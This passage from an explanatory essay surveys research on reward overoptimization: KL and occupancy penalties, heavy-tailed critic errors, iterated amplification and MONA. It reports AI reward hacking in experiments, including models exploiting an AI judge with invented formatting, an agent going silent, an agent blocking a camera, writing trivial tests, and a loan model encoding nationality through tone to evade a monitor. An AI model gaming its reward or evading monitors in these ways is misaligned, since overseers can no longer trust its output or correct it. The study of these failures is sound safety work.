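| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule as critic, the KL penalty brought no benefit and hindered the smaller model. With the judge as critic, the larger model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems when trained without a penalty. Models produced excessive brackets and invented formatting tags, which led the judge to give undeservedly high ratings. A KL penalty with a strength of 0.05 prevented the collapse, although the researchers took that value from earlier experiments and did not tune it for this task. In the smaller model, the gradient grew as the model began exploiting the judge, which might serve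 as a warning sign for developers who cannot measure true accuracy during training.

Some problems remain even with a reliable rule. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty and grouped the questions by how well the model initially did on similar ones. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four. With gradient regularization, all five groups improved over the same period.

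## When does staying close to the human policy still fail to prevent harm?

A fixed reference limits how far the final policy can move from the human's, no matter how many rounds the loop runs. This protects people only if every policy near the human's is safe. That assumption can fail when small changes accumulate over a long task, when the reference is a flawed model of the human, or when the critic occasionally makes enormous errors.

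### Small changes over a long task

Suppose a person makes 100 decisions in a row, and a quantilizer replaces each one with a choice from the top 1% of what that person might do. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the person would make 100 such choices in a row is 1 in 10^200, far lower than their 1 in 100 chance of producing a plan in their top 1%. A quantilizer that chose from the top 1% of whole plans could make any plan at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the person acted alone.

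A KL penalty on each decision has the same weakness. It lets a single action become at most exp(R/β) times as likely as under the human policy, but a sequence of N actions can become up to exp(NR/β) times as likely. For example, an agent might run a machine for 1,000 steps, with the option to skip a safety check at each step. The human skips the check 1% of the time, and the critic scores skipping it 1 unit higher than doing it. The machine breaks down if the agent skips 25 or more checks.

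| Policy | Checks skipped | KL divergence per step (nats) | For the whole episode | Chance of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Penalty on each step, β = 1 | 2.7% | 0.0097 | 9.7 | 66% |
| Budget of 1 nat per episode, spread evenly | 1.5% | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9% |

The per-step penalty allows the same change at every step, so the total change grows with the length of the task. A budget for the whole episode forces smaller changes per step in longer tasks. But KL divergence is an average over episodes, so an agent could act exactly like the human in most episodes and use its whole budget in a few. If the budget is one nat, an agent that used all of it to make breakdowns more likely could cause a breakdown in 14% of episodes.

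This problem is present after one round. More rounds don't make it worse if the reference is fixed and the critic is frozen. But if the reference moves, the second round raises the share of skipped checks to 6.9%, and the machine then almost always breaks down.

### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Small changes in behaviour can also lead to states the human never reaches. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a controller to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a critic that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the original policy's actions, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

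A penalty on action probabilities, whether KL or any of a broad family of alternatives, provably can't guarantee that a better penalised score means a better true outcome. One counterexample has a good state and a bad state that the policy can never leave. If the original policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step and the new one has a 2% chance, their action probabilities barely differ, but with γ = 0.99 the new policy spends about a third less discounted time in the good state.

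Their remedy is to penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose the critic's scores have a correlation of r with the true reward under the original policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ critic's gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does it than the original policy, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, any gain above 0.6 on the critic's scale guarantees a true improvement. In some tasks no policy makes the bracket positive, even though a better policy exists.

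The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
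| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst results on every task, but on two it brought little or no improvement over the original policy. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward would have trouble finding the best strength for either penalty. The occupancy penalty also relies on another neural network to estimate how the two policies' visits differ, and that estimate can be wrong.

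For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising departures from the human policy's actions is equivalent to penalising departures from its occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as developers train language models to use tools and hold longer conversations.

### A model of the human is not the human

In practice, the reference policy is a network trained to imitate the human, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to this imitator but far from the human. Training makes the KL divergence of the human from the imitator small, which ensures that the imitator rarely leaves out actions people take but does much less to stop it from adding actions they never take. If the imitator takes some action 0.1% of the time and the human never takes it, that divergence is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has zero KL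 divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the human.

Their main theorem shows how an optimizer could use such leftover probability. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every computable way of predicting the next action and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts actions that maximise reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Records of human behaviour can't distinguish the two programs, because the event hasn't happened yet.

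Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns at least that share of its probability to maximising reward. An optimizer that switches to this behaviour adds about Δ · log 2 nats of KL divergence from the imitator, once. If Δ is 100 bits, that is about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. In the theorem, the total divergence depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the reward function, the event and one number related to the target reward, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how safe the human is or, directly, on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this increases the divergence extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

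The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. It shows that a low-divergence, high-reward policy exists, but not that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if getting near-maximal reward is harmful, as it would be if the surest way to get it were to take control of the reward.

### What happened with a real language model?

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent penalised for its distance from Mixtral played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), and the agent had a fixed budget per conversation for its KL divergence from Mixtral.

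With a KL budget of 20 nats, about 0.08 per token, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

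A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to switch completely to a behavior that the reference policy shows in about one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even that small a share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the imitator.

Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total budget did not weaken the effect. Compared with the shorter conversation, the agent was silent about as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. The team had first tried the usual per-token penalty, but depending on its strength, it either failed to constrain the agent or kept it from learning anything. They advise developers to count the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

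The harm here was mild, and the experiment did not test one step of the argument. The theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe, but silence is simple to describe whether or not it maximises reward.

A fixed reference has this flaw from the first round, and repetition doesn't enlarge it. With a moving reference, the silent teacher would become the new standard. Silence would no longer count as a departure, and the next round could diverge by another 20 nats in a different way. A commenter on the essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a similar gradual process as a possible safety measure. The developer would ask a model for the work of a fairly good biologist, feed the results back into training, and let the model's standard for "fairly good" rise. The essay's author replies that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous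 system.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator gives them 60% and 30%. It asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

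If the set includes the true model of the human, this imitator never makes an action more likely than the human does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the human, and anything the human would never do stays impossible. By keeping more candidates in the set, a developer can make it as likely as desired that the true model stays there. The imitator then requests help more often, although the chance that it does so provably falls toward zero over time.

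Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, so the proposal has not been tested experimentally. An ensemble of networks might work, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Even a perfect version of the proposal would only restore the protection of a true human reference, and would not stop permitted changes from accumulating over a long task.

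### When the critic makes enormous errors

The limit exp(R/β) requires the critic's scores to span a finite range R. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the range is infinite. It treats the critic's score as the true value plus an error, and considers how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

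If scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the human policy. It does this by raising the probability of outputs that score above a threshold t to c/t. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. Suppose the human's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ and c = 10. The average score then rises by about 15 in each row below.

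| Threshold t | Human's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the chance of exceeding t fell exponentially, as e^−t, a similar change would require about 10 nats of KL divergence at any high threshold. With a heavy tail, for any policy and any β, another policy scores higher on the KL-penalised objective.

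If the true value is light-tailed, it can't change much when the KL divergence is almost zero. The critic's score then rises enormously while people get nothing better than the original policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where further optimization is useless from those where it is harmful, and show that the tail of the error determines which occurs. In the result of Kwa and colleagues, further optimization is useless rather than harmful, although their paper's title suggests otherwise. The result assumes a light-tailed true value, which excludes rare outputs bad enough to matter on average.

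If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. The error's tail also matters when a developer simply selects outputs with very high scores. An extreme score usually results from an extreme mistake if errors are heavy-tailed, but usually indicates a good output if they are light-tailed.

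It is a strong assumption that a critic's errors are independent of an output's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a critic whose errors are unbiased and light-tailed but occur only on outputs of near-average value. Almost all extreme scores then go to those outputs, so selecting more strongly for high scores stops producing better outputs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that light-tailed errors can then be harmful, with performance on the true goal falling faster when the tail is lighter.

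### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but the larger model's results were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring texts found only modest scores, on texts the language model would almost never write. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the language model, and its average score would be less than 0.03 higher.

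These results make the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for those models on ordinary text. They don't explain why reward models are still overoptimized, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true value. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

Later evidence suggests that training can itself produce heavy-tailed rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with unusual token sequences, including nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Finding light tails on ordinary text before training would therefore not rule out heavy tails later.

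Clipping the critic's scores restores a finite range, but it causes problems when extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped.

### Would another distance measure work better?

Some alternatives are worse than KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those the critic considers optimal, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the human.

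Zhang and colleagues instead use Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on actions that have become many times more likely:

D_α(π ‖ π0) = log( Σ π0(a) · ( π(a) / π0(a) )^α ) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so it is closely related to the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. Across the four rows of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 nats to almost nothing, but the Rényi divergence at α = 2 rises from 9.2 to 18.4. A policy that reaches a high score with almost no KL penalty would therefore incur a large Rényi penalty.

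They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in the critic's score for a class of heavy tails, in which the chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1. The theorem doesn't cover the power law in the table, which has a heavier tail. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, a 2026 theory paper, proves guarantees for KL penalties with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

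Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off, as it also did in the token attack. All of these runs used β = 1. Because Rényi divergence with α above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, the same β gives a stronger penalty, and some of the benefit may have come from policies simply moving less.

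One round of best-of-n also avoids the extreme failure, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely. Zhang and colleagues show that it raises the critic's score by at most on the order of (log n)^(1/θ). But K rounds of best-of-n amount to one round of best-of-n^K, so this limit grows in proportion to K^(1/θ). For θ = 0.5, ten rounds raise the limit about a hundredfold.

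## Can repeated improvement be safe without staying close to the demonstrator?

Caps, distance limits and fixed references are all meant to stop repeated improvement before the policy moves far from the human demonstrator. They also keep the policy from reaching good behaviour that people rarely show. The opposite strategy is to let the policy move as far as repeated improvement takes it, and to choose an improvement step whose end result is acceptable.

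### Christiano's fixed-point argument

Paul Christiano argued for this strategy in 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He starts from the problem that, in reinforcement learning, nobody knows where to get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about.

AlphaGo Zero suggests a different starting point, namely a procedure for improving policies. Its loop of tree search and distillation settles when further search no longer changes the policy:

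π = Distill( Amplify(π) )

Amplify is the improvement step, which here is the tree search. A policy that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, so a developer who wants a different end point can choose a different way to amplify.

The next argument works like a proof by induction. Suppose a procedure makes a policy more capable while preserving its alignment, meaning roughly that the policy still tries to do what people want. If the first policy is aligned and distillation faithfully copies the improved policy at each step, then every later policy is aligned too, even if none of them resembles the human demonstrator.

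Christiano grants that tree search toward a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but letting a policy "think longer" might. For example, a system could break a question into parts and answer each one, or return many times to a set of working notes. If the starting policy is already close enough to aligned, more thought may make it both smarter and more aligned.

That last premise is the weakest, and the essay presents it as a hope. With more time to think, the office assistant might realise that the employee would not want to lie, or it might come up with a more convincing excuse. Christiano considered designing an alignment-preserving step a tractable but unsolved research problem.

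### A human working with copies of the model

Christiano's version of such a loop is iterated amplification (also called iterated distillation and amplification), to which Sessa and colleagues compared BOND. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person asks one copy of the model about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and a third about how those attacks might interact, then combines the answers.

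*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this arrangement Amp(M), where M is the model. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The first model is useless, so the first round is ordinary imitation of a person working alone. If the person consults two copies each time and distillation is perfect, the model after n rounds answers as a team of 2^n − 1 people would. After ten rounds, that is a team of 1,023, which could produce answers that no individual would.

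In ordinary policy iteration, the equation for the end point does not include the human policy. In amplification, the human takes part in every round, so a different human would lead to a different end point. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, say the key difference from expert iteration is that there is no outside objective to score the answers. The goal is implicit in which subquestions the person asks and how they combine the replies.

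Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. One was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. Another was to find where an item ends up after up to 64 repeats of the same reshuffling. Such questions split naturally into smaller ones. For example, 64 repeats are the same as 32 followed by another 32.

A hard-coded program stood in for the human and split each question into parts. The researchers trained a second model to predict the program's decisions so that they could call the program less often, and this predictor generated most of the training data. They had to keep updating the predictor because the subanswers it responded to changed as the main model improved.

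The main model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question and combine the results.

The experiment shows that the loop can be stable and efficient without an outside score. It provides little evidence about whether the loop preserves alignment, because the program that replaced the human always split questions correctly and had no values to preserve. Christiano and colleagues also point out that it does not test whether people can break real problems into useful parts.

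### Do mistakes accumulate?

The induction fails if the distilled model does something that the amplified human would not have done. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* considers safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. A reply suggests possible remedies, including adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and tools for inspecting or verifying what a model has learned.

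The commenter doubts that a system restricted to such methods could keep up with unrestricted ones. They gave a 10% chance that an aligned system of this kind would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, giving the basic strategy perhaps as high as a 50% chance of eventually working for state-of-the-art agents.

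A simple calculation shows when ordinary mistakes accumulate. Suppose each answer depends on two subanswers, and each round adds a 1% chance of a new mistake by the person or in distillation. If E is the error rate after one round and m is the share of wrong subanswers that spoil the final answer, the error rate after the next round is at most

1% + 2mE

If every wrong subanswer spoils the result, this limit reaches 63% after six rounds. If half do, it rises by one percentage point per round. If only a quarter do, it never exceeds 2%. The person therefore has to catch or work around most of the mistakes in the subanswers, but doesn't have to be perfect. That may become harder as the questions get harder. Asking several copies of the same model may not help, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

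Another commenter objects that nothing checks the process against reality. In Go, the result of each game corrects a network's wrong predictions. A question-answering system could instead settle on answers that are only consistent with one another. For example, if a person answers a question by passing it unchanged to a copy and repeating the copy's reply, every possible answer is a fixed point.

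One response is that the chain ends with a person who has no model to consult. This works if each subquestion is simpler than the question it came from, as in the five test tasks. The objector accepts that the questions this person answers alone anchor the training data, but notes that even a simulated game between bad players produces a winner, and amplification has no such signal. Another response is that AlphaGo Zero is indeed better grounded and more likely to be stable, and that this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

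The objection that a continuous path can lead from an average human to a dangerous system also applies here. Defenders of amplification can reply that small steps make checking easier, since the overseer is always slightly more capable than the model it checks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes a version in which Amp(M), which consists of a person and copies of M, inspects M whenever the model being imitated changes. But a flaw in M may also affect the inspection. Demski's reply about repeated quantilizers, that judgement may improve faster than risk accumulates, has the same problem.

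### Imitating the amplified human or seeking their approval

A developer can train the new model either to imitate what the amplified human says or to produce answers that the amplified human rates highly. The two methods have different end points.

With perfect imitation, the process ends in a large tree of people, each consulting others. Such a tree might still make mistakes or behave oddly, as human organisations do, but its parts are familiar. Training on approval puts an optimizer between the people in that tree, and each optimizer searches for the answer that will get the best rating. The rating then acts as a critic, and the loop can exploit its errors. If the office assistant is trained by imitation, it would learn the invented excuse only if the amplified employee would write it. Training on approval could teach it the excuse if the amplified employee would be fooled by it, or would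 rate it by how pleased the recipient is.

Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they expected that in many important applications the system would learn a reward function from the amplified human and then maximise it. One reason is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Imitation, the safer form of the loop, may therefore be unable to solve some of the problems people would want it for.

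### Approval without long-term optimization

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, accept optimization for approval but limit it to one step at a time. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses each action partly for the rewards it will make available later. A MONA agent chooses the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

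where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is worth taking. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened after the action.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps that each earn little reward combine to earn a high one in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments and gave both methods the same feedback.

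| Environment | The exploit | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests | High measured reward, poor code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Summarising a loan application, then deciding on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Near-perfect score using nationality | About the best score possible without nationality |
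| Pushing a box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learns to block the camera | Pushes in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the loan task, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality before deciding, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The task was designed so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time.

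The ordinary learner evaded the monitor by changing the tone of its summaries according to the applicant's nationality. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary was favorable and cited her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary focused on how little money she had left. They confirmed the effect by swapping nationalities throughout the test data, which greatly reduced the ordinary learner's score and left the MONA agent's unchanged.

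In the box-pushing task, the agent was more likely to block the camera when it optimized further ahead. Adding noise to the overseer's judgement meant the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that takes only one step. In the coding task, for example, a model can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected result. The office assistant's lie is also a single action, so MONA would reinforce it if the overseer approved. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better oversight of individual steps and keeping each step small enough to evaluate.

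The method also gives up strong plans that no overseer would understand in advance, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. It doesn't guarantee safety either, even within its intended scope. The agent might carry out the first half of an exploit because that half looks good for other reasons, or it might have acquired long-term goals from another part of its training.

### What if the overseer learns from results?

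Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA takes one step of policy improvement over the expert. The step is greedy with respect to a frozen critic, so repeating it with the same overseer changes nothing.

The result changes if the overseer learns between rounds which actions led to high rewards. In the stop-or-climb task, an overseer who expects the human to make the next decision values climbing at 0.5 and approves of stopping. After the first round, the overseer could test the new policy in B, see it finish for a recorded reward of 5, and approve of climbing in the second round. The agent optimizes only one step in each round, but together the two rounds are Howard's policy iteration. If the recorded 5 is a mistake and finishing really loses 10, the short horizon doesn't prevent that loss.

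Records from real training could contain the necessary examples. In the coding task, models trained with MONA also tried the multi-step exploit during exploration, but did not learn to prefer it. An overseer trained on the scores of those attempts would learn that easy tests lead to high rewards and begin to approve of such tests.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to form approval, listed here in roughly decreasing order of safety.

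| How the overseer judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task from there | Rejects useful plans that they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent continues | Misjudges a single step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a high reward from an exploit and doesn't report the exploit |
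| Finishes the task and uses the reward obtained | The agent nudges the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Most exploits return, except those the simulator can't represent |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They tested something close to the fourth method in the loan task. A frozen copy of the decision-maker finished each application, and its reward served as approval for the summary. Freezing the later policy did not prevent the exploit, because the model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen decision-maker. The result also matters for AggreVaTe and other methods that score an action by what happens when the human takes over, since an agent may learn to set the human up to make mistakes.

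In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out approval scores that a developer has reverse-engineered from outcomes. The discussion below the post covers a similar case, in which a trusted but weaker model acts on a stronger model's advice. The stronger model is rewarded only with the weaker one's approval, and the weaker one learns over time which advice works.

One participant replies that this is close to fatal for the safety argument, because the weaker model would learn to accept all the advice and would no longer constrain the stronger one. The proposer responds that the weaker model can only reward ideas whose success it can predict, so some of its values should carry over. Another participant expects a small amount of such training to produce something in between, with no guarantee about what. None of them had tested it.

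Overseers can still use experience. MONA aims to exclude plans that the overseer doesn't understand, so a person who understands why an earlier plan succeeded can approve a similar one. The danger comes from approving actions only because high scores followed them in the past. It may be hard to tell which of the two an overseer is doing, particularly if the overseer is a neural network.

The overseer could also improve without learning from results. Commenters on the blog post suggest combining MONA with amplification by using copies of the agent as judges and giving them more time to think, so that the judges improve along with the agent. In one version, copies debate each step in front of a person, who prefers several understandable steps to one correct leap they can't follow. This works only if the debate doesn't mislead the person, so it again depends on how reliable the critic is.

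In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test learned overseers in the box-pushing task. In the data released with the original paper, a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the exploit 91.5% of the time. A network trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never used it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of the exploit. Heath used the difference between the estimates as approval.

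The best agent trained this way never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The overseer's classifiers had also learned from examples of the exploit, an advantage that an overseer that learned only from rewards would not have. The experiment did not retrain the overseer on the agent's results and repeat the process. Heath leaves approval based on completed or simulated attempts to future work.
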